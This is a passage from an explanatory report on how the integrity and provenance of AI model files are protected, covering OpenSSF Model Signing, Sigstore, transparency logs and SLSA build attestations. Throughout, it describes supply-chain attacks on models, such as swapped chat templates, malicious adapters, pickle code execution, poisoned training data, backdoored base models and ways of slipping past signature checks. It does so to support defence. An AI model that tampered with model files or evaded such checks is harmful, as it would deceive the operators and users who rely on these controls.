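# Provenance and integrity of foundation and embedding models: signing, SLSA-style attestations and incident terms in provider contracts

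## What a model is made of and who handles it before it runs

People distribute AI models as folders of files. Most organisations that use a model did not train it. They download the folder from a public site or pay for access to a copy that someone else runs. Either way, several parties have usually handled the model before its first answer reaches a user. The user may want to know about the model's integrity, meaning whether anyone has altered it since its release, and its provenance, meaning how it came to exist.

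A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many tasks, such as powering chat assistants. An embedding model turns text or other input into a vector, a list of numbers, so that software can find similar items by comparing their vectors, as many search systems do. Either kind can be open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, or hosted, meaning it stays on the provider's computers and customers can use it only through a service.

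### The files

Nearly all of the folder, by size, is weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes, together with its architecture. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, points out that nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading its weights. There are too many of them, and testing covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Tampering with the weights can therefore change the model in ways that inspection will not reveal.

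The smaller files matter as much as the weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that the configuration file gives the number of layers, the vocabulary size and similar facts, which the loading software needs to build an empty network before it can load the weights. The tokenizer cuts text into the units that the network takes as input, so changing it changes what the network receives. A chat template arranges a conversation into the single run of text that a chat model continues, with markers to show whose turn it is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which descend from the same base model but expect different markers and perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

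An adapter is a small extra set of weights that modifies a larger model. The clinical adapter released with *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) has about 10 million parameters and loads on top of Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million. A malicious adapter can change the model's behaviour while the base weights remain as published, a risk that *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists alongside tampering with tokenizers. Some models also come with Python loader code, which the standard software needs because it does not support the model's architecture.

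All of these parts can change what the model does. Whether they can also run code on the user's machine depends largely on the file format. Pickle, Python's general way of saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. Whoever wrote the file can therefore run any code they like on the user's machine. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a leading machine-learning framework, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still called its use pervasive. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend replacing it with the safetensors format, which holds only the numbers and a plain description of their layout.

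A safer weights file can still leave risks in the code and configuration used with it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the formats of five popular frameworks. Formats that hold only weights require the user to get the architecture code from another source, which the user must also trust. In Keras, a configuration file that looked like plain data could name Python functions that ran on loading, until version 3.9 restricted what such a file may import.

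A chat template is also a small program, though in a restricted template language, and a well-designed loader limits it to assembling text. Loader code runs by design, and the user normally consents by switching on a setting such as trust_remote_code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied this practice across five model-sharing platforms. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, warned in 2026 that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of Hugging Face's Transformers library could write a model's Python files to disk before asking the user for consent. Embedding models can need loader code as well. In *How to deploy a Hugging Face model that requires trust_remote_code=True*, a question on the forum of the search engine OpenSearch, a user asked how to deploy Jina AI's embedding models, which require that setting.

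### From the laboratory to the user

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was produced and distributed in the usual way. Alibaba gathered data, trained the model and uploaded the resulting folder to Hugging Face, a model hub, which is a site that stores and distributes models. Hugging Face held over 2.1 million models when Digregorio and colleagues wrote. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and suspicious pickle content. The other four hubs in their comparison documented no such scanning.

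The files are too large for many laptops, so a third party makes smaller ones. An account named bartowski takes the laboratory's weights, converts them to GGUF (the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers), runs the model over sample text to estimate which weights matter most, and then quantises the weights, storing them at lower precision, often about four bits each. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, retraced these steps. The quantised file, which is what many people run, is a new artefact and cannot match the laboratory's original byte for byte. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, Liu and Tsai found that 198, from 61 publishers, had usable model files.

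A third party that quantises a model can sign its own file, but the signature shows only that the file came from whoever holds that key. A dishonest quantiser can validly sign a sabotaged file. Since the quantiser is usually not the laboratory, no signature connects its file to the laboratory's.

The integrator then builds the model into a product, often by writing its name into a program that downloads it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the use of one sentiment classifier that a security database had flagged because loading it could run arbitrary code. It had more than 655,000 downloads. They found 594 references to it in 449 code repositories, 24 models that others had fine-tuned from it, and 82 public applications on Hugging Face that used it. None of the recurring patterns they found in code that used flagged models included a check of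 where the model came from. This result does not show how integrators in general behave, because the sample contains only projects that use flagged models, and a company may check files in a deployment system that its source code does not show. It is consistent with *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), which reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue but that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model remains manual work.

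The final user sees an application. They may not know that it contains a third party's model, let alone which version.

Customers see less of a hosted model, because they get only a model name and an interface for sending requests. The provider runs the same kinds of files, but may quantise them to save memory and may add its own instructions to each request. It can replace any of these without changing the model's name. Ngo, a Microsoft employee writing for the software-security group SAFECode, notes that a bill of materials (a machine-readable list of components) for a closed model may contain only the vendor's name, the model version and a file hash. The hash is of little use to customers because they never receive the file to check it against.

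According to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, a customer who imports a model into the hosting service Amazon Bedrock supplies the weights in safetensors format, the configuration files and any custom chat template. The customer knows exactly which files they supplied, but relies on the host to run those files and no others.

### Four tools and a toy model

A digest is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file, computed by a hash function. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character digest. Changing a single byte of the file changes the digest, and a good hash function makes it impractical to build a different file with the same digest. For a folder, the publisher lists every file with its digest in a manifest.

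A digital signature ties a digest to a key. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if the content has changed or if a different key made the signature. The person checking also needs to know whose key it is. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, links keys to login accounts. The publisher's computer generates a new key pair, the publisher logs in with, say, a Google or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that binds the public key to that account for about ten minutes. The publisher no longer needs the private key after signing, so it doesn't have to be protected for years.

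A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signing events, so anyone watching it can detect a later deletion or alteration. Its entries are the leaves of a tree of digests. When the log's server accepts an entry, it returns an inclusion proof, which consists of the neighbouring digests on the path from that entry to the root. Anyone can use these digests to recompute the root and confirm that the entry is there. Each level of the tree halves the search, so a log of a million entries needs only about twenty digests. The log does not prevent misuse, but publishers can search it for signatures they never made. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes a limitation: a file signed once and uploaded to two sites carries the same signature on both, and the log does not record which site delivered it.

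An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party about an artefact. A typical one records that a file with a given digest came from running a particular program on inputs with given digests. SLSA, a specification that grades how trustworthy such build records are, relies on such attestations.

A toy model might have three files: weights, a tokenizer and a chat template. The laboratory computes a digest for each file (say 7a1f, c093 and 52be, invented and shortened here) and posts the digests on the download page. It then signs a manifest of all three files, logs the signature and attests to how it made the weights. A user who knows which laboratory should have signed the model downloads the folder and checks it.

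| What goes wrong | Posted digests | Signed manifest | Transparency log | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The download garbles the weights | Detect it | Detects it | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| An intruder at the hub swaps the template and edits the posted digests | Miss it | Detects it | Adds nothing | Adds nothing, as it covers only the weights |
| A thief takes over the laboratory's signing account and signs altered weights | Miss it | Misses it | Lets the laboratory find the false entry | Misses it if the thief signs a false one too |
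| A third party quantises the weights and signs the result | Do not match | Fails as the laboratory's, passes as the third party's | Records the third party's signature | Can name the original weights, on the third party's word |
| The laboratory unknowingly trained on poisoned data | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it | Can name the dataset, which helps once someone discovers the poison |

The check catches the intruder's swap only because the manifest covers the template. If the laboratory had signed only the weights, the check would have passed and the model would still have misbehaved. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes such partial signing as common practice, with templates and metadata often left unsigned, and acknowledges that signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would stop its attack. IBM's instructions for checking a signed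 model, a feature it still calls experimental, are a real counterpart to the toy example. They require that the user has not added, removed or modified any files, and they name the IBM identity that must have made the signature. Checking the identity matters because a file signed by a stranger would also pass verification against that stranger's identity.

### Integrity, provenance and safety

Digests and signatures are used to check integrity, meaning whether a file is the one the publisher released. Attestations record provenance, meaning who made the file, by what process and from what inputs. Neither integrity nor provenance establishes that a model is safe to use. The poisoned model in the last row of the table is intact and may be well documented, and a model with no signature or documentation may be harmless. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who advocate signing, say that a signature alone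 gives the user no information about what a model does or how its publisher made it.

Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that if a developer learns of an attack on its training platform, good provenance records let it quickly identify which models need analysis and retraining.

People who work on these problems disagree about what users most need. Open-source security engineers want publishers to sign the complete set of released files and users to verify them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents this approach. Standards groups, such as those behind SLSA and the bill-of-materials formats SPDX and CycloneDX, want a machine-readable record of what went into a model and how its maker built it. Verification researchers, including Liu and Tsai, consider a publisher's signed claims insufficient and want outsiders to be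 able to recompute or test the model independently. Procurement lawyers and regulators tend to favor enforceable duties, because a customer of a hosted model has no files to check. Ngo cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires software makers to keep a bill of materials. The groups overlap. Maruseac and Meiklejohn, who worked on the signing library, also co-wrote Google's white paper on provenance.

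## The case for signing released model files

Users usually download models from a hub rather than directly from the laboratory that trained them. Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this arrangement to replace a published model with a malicious one. They propose that publishers sign their models through Sigstore so that users can detect the swap. They also warn about models trained on poisoned or restricted data. Signing the files doesn't address that risk, so they want publishers to prove facts about their datasets as well.

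The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, argues for what it calls the claimant model in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), whose editors came from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters. A producer signs its own claim about an AI model, with no need for a central body to certify the model as good. The signature ties the producer's identity to the content of the claim. Before relying on the claim, a consumer decides whether to trust that identity and then checks the signature. If the claim turns out to be false, consumers can trust the producer less from then on.

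A claim about a model can cover its integrity, its provenance, or a property such as its benchmark score. The signatures that publishers now attach to released files mostly cover integrity.

CoSAI's strongest argument for signing is that a compromised hub cannot alter a model unnoticed if users check the producer's signature. CoSAI concludes that signing eliminates this risk completely, but that is true only for users who do check and who learned the producer's identity from somewhere other than the hub. CoSAI also says that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence. This does not follow, because a valid signature on a faulty model is good evidence that the producer released it.

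### From a folder to a signature

In 2025, a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format for signing model files. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer did much of the work. The free program model-signing implements the format.

The program first computes a digest for every file in the model's folder. By default, it uses SHA-256 and hashes each file whole, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation. For very large models, it can split files into 1 GB shards and hash several at once, which is faster but makes the list of digests longer.

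The manifest lists each file's path and digest. The publisher signs the manifest rather than each file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that separate signatures would let users mix signed files that were never meant to work together. Someone could pair last year's tokenizer with this year's weights, and every signature would pass. Before signing, the program puts the manifest into a canonical form so that the same files always produce the same bytes.

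The program then writes the manifest into an in-toto statement. In-toto is a framework for making signed statements about software, and its *Statement layer specification* requires each statement to name a subject (what it is about) and allows a predicate (what it asserts). In the current OMS layout, the subject is the whole model, identified by one root digest computed from the file digests, and the predicate lists the files and the settings used to hash them. Other documents, such as a SLSA record of how the model was made, can therefore refer to a model of forty files by a single digest. Red Hat's article and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program's introductory page, describe an older layout in which every file is a separate subject, but Sigstore's *model_signing*, the reference documentation for the same version, places the components in the predicate.

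The next layer is a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), which keeps the statement and its signature in one file. The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds the verification material a stranger needs to check the signature: a public key, a certificate chain, or a short-lived certificate with proof of an entry in the transparency log.

The finished bundle is a small file, named model.sig by default, that is stored alongside the model. Because the signature is detached, the publisher does not have to modify or repackage the weights. CoSAI considered placing the signature inside the model files but rejected the idea because every new file format would need its own way of carrying one.

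### What the check covers

Verification reverses the signing steps. hsiangjenli's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* lists them for the current layout. The program opens the bundle, checks the signature on the envelope, extracts the predicate, hashes the files on disk with the recorded settings, compares the results with the signed list and finally compares the root digest. The user must also state whose signature to expect, and the documentation offers no default because no sensible one exists.

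Verification checks the set of files as well as their contents. In Red Hat's demonstration, the user signs an IBM Granite model and deletes its configuration file, and the next check fails with a signature mismatch. An added file also causes a failure, unless the user sets an option, recorded in Sigstore's *Releases*, to ignore unsigned files. That option is convenient when a folder has gathered notes and logs, but software that loads models looks for files by name, so an attacker might add a file that the publisher never had and that the loader will read. NVIDIA, which uses OMS for packaged agent skills as well as models, advises strict verification for production releases unless someone has documented a reason for permitting extra files.

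The program leaves files belonging to the git version-control system out of the check, and the signer can exclude others, such as a README. It rejects symbolic links (pointers to files elsewhere) unless the user allows them. In December 2025 a contributor, ralphbean (2025), proposed also excluding attestation files by default, so that parties could add signed statements about a model over its lifetime without breaking the original signature. Exclusions are safe as long as the excluded files cannot affect what the model does. The signer and the user have to check this themselves because the program cannot determine it.

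### Keys, certificates and logins

OMS does not prescribe how a publisher proves its identity. Maruseac and colleagues list bare keys, self-signed certificates, a company's own certificate system, and keyless signing through a public or private instance of Sigstore.

With a bare key, the publisher keeps a private key and gives users the public one. With a certificate, an authority also vouches that the key belongs to the publisher. In both cases the publisher has to protect the private key for years, and anyone who copies it can sign anything as the publisher. To reduce this risk, the signing program can use a hardware device that signs without releasing the key.

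Keyless signing, Sigstore's way of tying a key to a login, removes the need for a long-lived secret. The login yields an identity token, which Sigstore's certificate authority exchanges for a short-lived certificate. Automated jobs can also have identities. A GitHub Actions job is identified by its repository, workflow file and branch. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can check the signature long after the certificate has expired. This works because the time in the log entry shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

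| Method | What the user must know beforehand | What an attacker needs to sign as the publisher | What might expose the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The publisher's public key | The private key | Nothing in the signature; the publisher has to discover the theft |
| Certificate | The root certificate of an authority | The private key, or control of the authority | Nothing in the signature; the publisher or authority has to discover the theft |
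| Keyless | The publisher's login identity and login provider | The login account or automated job, the login provider, or Sigstore's certificate authority | An entry in the public log, if the publisher watches it |

Keyless signing replaces a stored private key with a login and several outside services. This suits a publisher that would otherwise leave a key file on a shared server, but the benefit is less clear for a company with a well-run hardware key store. The clearest advantage is that a thief who signs with a stolen login must create a public log entry that the real owner can find, whereas signing with a stolen private key leaves no public trace. Sigstore tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity, and a publisher that never does so gets little benefit from it.

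Whichever method the publisher uses, the user has to get the right key or identity from a trustworthy source. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from the servers of NVIDIA's NGC catalogue. An intruder with full control of those servers could replace all three, and a first-time user's check would still pass. A user who had saved the certificate before the intrusion would detect the replacement.

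### A 14-gigabyte example

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has about 14 GB of weights. Hashing them at 1 GB per second takes 14 seconds. Seven processor cores working on 1 GB shards could finish in about two seconds if the disk could supply 7 GB per second. The tokenizer, configuration and chat template are small enough that hashing them adds negligible time.

If an attacker alters only the chat template, the weights and the signature file remain exactly as published, so a program that checks only the cryptographic signature on the envelope would report success. A program that also hashes the template on disk would detect the change, because the template's digest, and therefore the root digest, would differ from the signed one. The attacker can try to get around this check, with varying success.

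| What the attacker does besides altering the template | Signature on the manifest | Signer's identity | File digests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Passes | Passes | Template fails | Rejected |
| Edits the template's digest in the manifest | Fails | Not reached | Not reached | Rejected |
| Signs a new manifest with the attacker's own account | Passes | Fails | Pass | Rejected |
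| Deletes the signature file | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Depends on the user's policy |
| Nothing more, but the user's settings skip the template | Passes | Passes | Pass | Accepted |

The last two rows describe user mistakes; the cryptography works as intended in both. An attacker can easily bypass signing if a system loads models that have no signature.

### What hashing costs

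*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured about 9 milliseconds to sign a model's digest on a graphics processor (GPU), but reading and hashing the weights takes much longer. In the same paper, this took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, depending on the hash function. At that slowest rate, the 14 GB model would take about 42 seconds. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives a time of several minutes for a 100 GB model, which fits the same rate.

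How much hashing slows a download depends on when it happens. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) timed SHA-256 on a rented cloud server with artefacts sized like real models. Hashing the data as it arrived made a 14 GB download take 0.05% longer, which is within measurement noise. A separate pass after the download added 7% at 14 GB and 53% at 140 GB. The percentage rose mostly because the smaller file was still in the server's memory after the download, whereas the server had to read the larger one back from disk. The extra 1,186 seconds at 140 GB work out at about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit.

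On a server with a much faster disk and network, hashing might add noticeable time to the download. The study also did not time the signature check, which in keyless mode can involve contacting Sigstore's servers, though the time this takes does not grow with the size of the model. Even so, these figures strongly suggest that checking a model once, on arrival, is not too slow.

Faster methods are more useful when an operator wants to check a model every time it loads. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory, dividing them into small blocks and combining the digests in a tree so that thousands of threads can work at once. Its best variant ran between 11 and 269 times faster than a CPU, with the top figure for the hash function SHA3. On the same GPU, the speed-up for SHA-256, the OMS default, was at most about 30 times over CPUs using their special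 instructions for that hash. Sentry needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

Hashing on the GPU also narrows a security gap. If the CPU checks the files and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker who already has access to the machine might change them in between. Spoczynski and Melara, at Intel Labs, want the check and the computation to happen in the same protected area of hardware, which depends on Intel technology that was not yet available when they wrote.

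Sentry is faster and leaves a smaller gap, but it can only supplement a check of the whole folder, not replace it. Its model digest covers only the weights as the GPU holds them, so it would miss the altered chat template. Because Sentry combines blocks in a tree, its digest also differs from the plain SHA-256 digest in a standard OMS manifest, and the publisher would have to supply a signed Sentry digest as well.

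### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, and says it was the first major hub operator to do so. It signs just before publication, so the signature does not rule out earlier tampering. CoSAI advises producers to sign at the end of training and again at publication, since an insider could tamper with the model in between. Signed versions carry a badge in the catalogue, and NVIDIA's example of the badge shows a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's certificate verifies that copy, so the signature shows that NVIDIA released the files, but users have to trust NVIDIA that the model came from Meta.

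OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's hub Kaggle in which authors upload models as usual and the hub signs them automatically, using the uploader's Kaggle identity and a short-lived Sigstore certificate. The study describes signing as integrated into Kaggle in one place and as an experiment in another, and the details fit an experiment. Signing at upload requires no extra effort from authors, which probably matters more for adoption than any cryptographic detail. But it gives up part of what CoSAI promises. If the hub vouches for the uploader's identity and creates the signature, a compromised hub can sign altered models, and so can anyone who steals the uploader's account. The public log can still be used to detect such signatures.

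Publishers can sign models on Hugging Face without the hub's help, because the signature is another file in the repository. IBM does this for its Granite models. Sigstore's developers designed their library so that Hugging Face could build it in, and in April 2025 Red Hat still listed such integration among its hopes for the future. People who download models from Hugging Face depend on each publisher choosing to sign.

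Checking is further behind, and the July 2026 study explains why for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers across many machines. Kubernetes operators can already refuse to start a container whose image lacks a valid signature, but the model is usually not in the image. KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes, downloads the weights from a storage bucket or a hub after that check, so the check doesn't cover them. A tool that Red Hat distributes can add an OMS check to containers, but only to those an operator selects, and it has no information about how KServe fetched the files.

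The KServe contributor who wrote the study proposed putting the check in the component that downloads the model. An operator could pin an expected digest, require a signature from a named identity, or both. In enforcing mode, the service would not start after any failed check, including a missing signature. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

The proposal also deals with a weakness that the chat-template example leaves out, which is that an old model's signature stays valid. An attacker who controls the storage bucket can therefore restore last year's version, with any flaw the publisher has since fixed, and it will pass the signature check. The proposal has operators specify the model's name and, where possible, its version along with the signer, but it leaves open how to make sure that a version is recent.

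### Three levels of maturity

CoSAI expects organisations to adopt signing in stages, which it calls maturity levels. At the basic artefact integrity level, the producer signs the model as an opaque set of files, binding them to its own identity. At the signature chaining and lineage level, signatures also link a model to those it came from, so a user of a fine-tuned model can trace it back to the base model. The highest level adds structured attestations about how the producer developed the model, what properties it has and which rules it meets. An organisation's software can then check these attestations against a policy automatically and, for example, reject any model trained on a forbidden dataset.

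The signatures that NVIDIA and IBM tell users to check belong to the basic level. OMS has room for more, but Maruseac and colleagues describe an annotations section for further information as a future addition. CoSAI also expects an awkward period in which companies at different levels exchange models, and advises those at higher levels to keep fallback procedures for suppliers that provide only basic signatures. This is realistic, but a company with a strict policy will then apply a looser one to the suppliers that give it the least information.

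### If nobody checks

Critics can object that a signature protects no one if users don't verify it, and the state of adoption gives them good grounds. If users never check signatures, an attacker can alter the files without stealing a key or forging anything.

Even NVIDIA's customers must do some work to verify a model's signature. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the user of a model packaged in one of the company's ready-made containers must find a 64-character profile identifier, use it to look up a version tag inside the container, and then download the signature for that version. Administrators may do this once before an audit, but few will repeat it at every deployment.

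Advocates of signing reply that checking should be automatic. Sigstore's developers want hubs to verify signatures at upload and training software to sign whenever it saves a model. CoSAI wants hubs to reject models with invalid signatures or with files missing from the manifest. A hub that rejects a bad upload protects everyone who would have downloaded it. However, a hub's check does not protect users from the hub itself, so organisations with more at stake still need their own checks.

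Signing a model has some value even while few people verify the signatures. If the publisher later learns that someone altered copies of the model, anyone holding a copy can check the signature to find out whether their copy was altered, provided the publisher signed the model before the incident. This benefit is much weaker than preventing the incident, and a trustworthy record of the digests would provide most of it.

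The objection is therefore a reason not to treat signing as a complete answer, and to work on verification next. Signing takes a publisher seconds per release. Users have more work to do, because they have to build the check into every system that loads a model, decide whose signatures to accept and refuse to run models that fail the check.

### If the algorithms weaken

A signature's trustworthiness depends on the mathematics behind it. Cryptographers expect large quantum computers to break the most widely used kinds of signature, and the United States has published post-quantum standards for methods designed to withstand such machines.

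The model-signing guide names only elliptic-curve keys, which are one of the kinds at risk. A signing key held in a hardware device must use one of three standard curves. If someone learned to forge these signatures, they could sign altered weights as any publisher, and the signatures on models released years ago would also lose their value. Keyless signing would also be vulnerable, because it relies on signatures by the login provider, the certificate authority and the log as well as the publisher's own.

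An outsider who wanted to pass off an altered file under an existing digest would have to find a second file with that digest. A dishonest publisher has the easier task of preparing two files with the same digest in advance, one to show to reviewers and one to distribute. OMS allows for a change of hash function, because the program already offers BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 as alternatives to SHA-256 and records which one the signer used.

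Replacing the signature algorithm would take little computation. The signature is detached, so a publisher could sign the same manifest with a new kind of key and upload a new bundle of a few kilobytes without changing the weights. OMS also isn't tied to one kind of key, which should let it accept a new one without a redesign. Spoczynski and Melara built their framework to allow for post-quantum methods.

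Retiring the old algorithm is the harder part. As long as users' software accepts elliptic-curve signatures, a forger can keep producing them, and a publisher's new signature protects only users whose software requires it. Every verifier would need an update, and models whose publishers never re-sign them would have to lose their trusted status. Neither the introduction to OMS by Maruseac and colleagues, nor CoSAI's paper, nor the guide to version 1.1.1 of the program gives a schedule for this or names a post-quantum replacement. An organisation that adopts signing now should keep a list of which models it accepts under which keys, so that it can find and replace them when the algorithm is retired.

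## The case for recording how a model was made

A signature shows who released a model, but not what went into it. Suppose a company runs forty models that it fine-tuned (trained further on new data) over two years, and a researcher then shows that a public dataset contains poisoned examples. All forty signatures still pass, so they don't help the company find which models were trained on that dataset. If nobody recorded the training data, the company has to rely on old job scripts and people's memories.

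If each model comes with a signed provenance record listing the digests of its inputs, the company can search the records for the dataset's digest and find, say, six models. It then searches for the digests of those six, in case anyone built another model from them, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. The same search works for a base model with a backdoor or a compromised release of a training framework. A company can also use the records before anything goes wrong, by refusing to run a model whose record shows unexpected inputs.

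The cluster that trains the model has to make the record during training. Grác and Ukrop point out in *Unpacking AI's black box* that details such as the hardware, the library versions and the amount of computation are often available only then.

### What SLSA grades

SLSA, pronounced "salsa", is the best-developed specification for such records. It was designed for ordinary software and is now at version 1.2. SLSA's analogy for laypeople likens a bill of materials to the ingredient label on a packet of food, and SLSA to the hygiene rules and tamper-evident seals that make the label believable.

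SLSA version 1.2 has two tracks, Build and Source, each divided into levels. The Build track grades how hard it would be to falsify an artefact's build record. Level 0 provides no guarantees.

| Build Level | What has to happen | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build platform automatically writes a record, which may be unsigned and incomplete | Honest mistakes, such as building from code that is not in the official repository | Anyone who edits or invents a record |
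| 2 | A hosted platform, not someone's workstation, writes and signs the record | Changes to the artefact or the record after the build | Tampering during the build, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by insiders, other users or thieves with stolen logins | An attacker able to break the platform itself, or a producer that means harm |

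The Source track grades how an organisation manages its code. Level 1 requires a version control system. At Level 2, the hosting system keeps an unbroken history and issues a signed record of each change. At Level 3, it continuously enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches. At Level 4, two trusted people must approve every change.

SLSA's *Source* track covers a model's training scripts and configuration well, but it suits datasets poorly. It requires hosts to show reviewers readable comparisons of plain-text changes, but two people could still approve a change to two million rows that neither has read.

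Two further tracks are working drafts, which the project may replace or discard. The Build Environment track covers the machines that run builds. SLSA's *Tracks* describes the Dependency track as grading how an organisation takes in third-party components. At the lowest level, the organisation records each component's identity. At the middle level, all components arrive by a configured route, and the platform checks their identities and signs the result. At the top level, nobody can bypass the route, and a malicious component cannot falsify the record about itself.

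SLSA's Build Level 4 is still only an idea. An early draft had a version of it that required a complete list of inputs, no undeclared inputs and reproducible output.

### Treating a training run as a build

In SLSA's model, a user of a build platform, called a tenant, requests a build. The platform's control plane, which the tenant cannot control, reads the request, fetches the first inputs and starts a separate environment. The tenant's steps run in that environment and can do almost anything. From Level 2 up, the control plane then writes the provenance.

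A training run fits this description fairly well. The research team is the tenant, and the scheduler and the services that start jobs are the control plane. The machines working on the run together form the build environment. The base model, the datasets and the container image (a packaged copy of the software the job needs) are dependencies, and the output is the model folder.

The control plane has to sign because a training script that held the key could sign a false account of itself. For released files, Sigstore instead recommends that the training workflow itself obtain a short-lived certificate for signing. This shows which workflow released the files, but it would not be enough for Level 3 provenance if the training script could also reach the certificate.

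Even a Level 3 SLSA record doesn't show that the recorded job actually trained the model. SLSA lets build steps report the digest of their own output, because any build could copy a file from its inputs to its outputs, and checking the digest wouldn't reveal that. A "training" job could download finished weights from elsewhere, copy them to the output folder and stop after a minute. The record would still list the correct cluster and code, and someone would have to read the code or notice the short running time to detect the copying. The record ties a model to the code that ran, but someone still has to decide whether that code is acceptable.

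### The record for one embedding model

Suppose a software company fine-tunes bge-m3, a public embedding model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on 420,000 pairs of customer questions and help articles so that its support search finds the right article. The company's cluster writes a provenance record in SLSA's format, an in-toto statement like the one inside an OMS signature. The names and digests below are invented, and the digests are shortened.

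| Field | Entry in the example | Purpose and status |
|---|---|---|
| subject | support-search-embed, root digest 9e41 | Ties the record to this exact folder |
| predicateType | SLSA provenance, version 1 | Lets software interpret the rest |
| buildType | Link to the company's description of "fine-tune an embedding model from a configuration file" | Fixes the meaning of the parameters; required from Level 1 |
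| externalParameters | Repository search-training, branch main, file support.yaml | What the team requested; required from Level 1 and complete at Level 3 |
| internalParameters | Eight GPUs from pool B | Chosen by the cluster; optional |
| resolvedDependencies | Commit 77ab of search-training; bge-m3, digest 3c07; dataset help-pairs, digest d1f8; container image, digest 60be | The inputs; best effort at every level |
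| builder.id | The company's training cluster, isolated mode | Identifies the platform that users have to trust; required from Level 1 |
| builder.version and builderDependencies | Scheduler version 4.2 | Optional |
| metadata | Run 20817, from 21:00 on 3 November to 06:10 on 4 November | Helps an investigator find the logs; optional |
| byproducts | Digests of the training log and the test results | Useful after an incident; optional |

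The learning rate and the number of passes over the data do not appear because they are in support.yaml. SLSA recommends this layout. Comparing one repository name that stays the same for every run is much easier for a user than judging a long list of settings that changes each time.

To check the model, the user's software hashes the folder and compares the root digest with the one in the record. It then verifies the signature and confirms that this signer may sign for this cluster. Without this last check, any trusted signer could issue records in the name of any trusted platform. The cluster's identity determines the Build Level, which someone has to establish beforehand by assessing the cluster. This takes skilled manual work, but a company can do it occasionally and let software check every model the cluster produces.

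Next, the software compares the build type and external parameters with the values the user expects. The producer may publish those values, or the user may accept the first record and investigate later changes. The software should reject any external parameter it does not recognise. Checking the dependencies is the last step in SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification, and it is optional.

Skipping the dependency check is risky for models. If an employee trains from a private copy of the repository, the record shows the copy and the check on external parameters fails. But if support.yaml asks for "the latest help pairs" and somebody swaps the dataset, the external parameters stay the same. The new digest appears only among the dependencies, so a user who doesn't check them accepts the model. The company can prevent this by writing the digest of each dataset and base model into the configuration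 file and making the job stop if the data do not match. Swapping the dataset then requires a change to the repository, where the Source track's controls apply. Users should also check the dependencies.

### What each level would demand of the cluster

At Level 1, the company's cluster has to write this record automatically for every run. The company has to train in a consistent way and pass the record on to users. A single workstation could meet these requirements. The record would show if a team had accidentally trained from an outdated branch, but anyone could forge it.

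SLSA Level 2 requires the job to run on hosted servers, which may belong to the company. The scheduler must fill in the required fields from its own data and sign the record. The training script may still supply the list of dependencies, so the dataset's digest could be whatever the script reported. SLSA sets no minimum strength for the controls that keep the team from tampering with the record. Level 2 is meant to deter people who would lose their jobs if caught.

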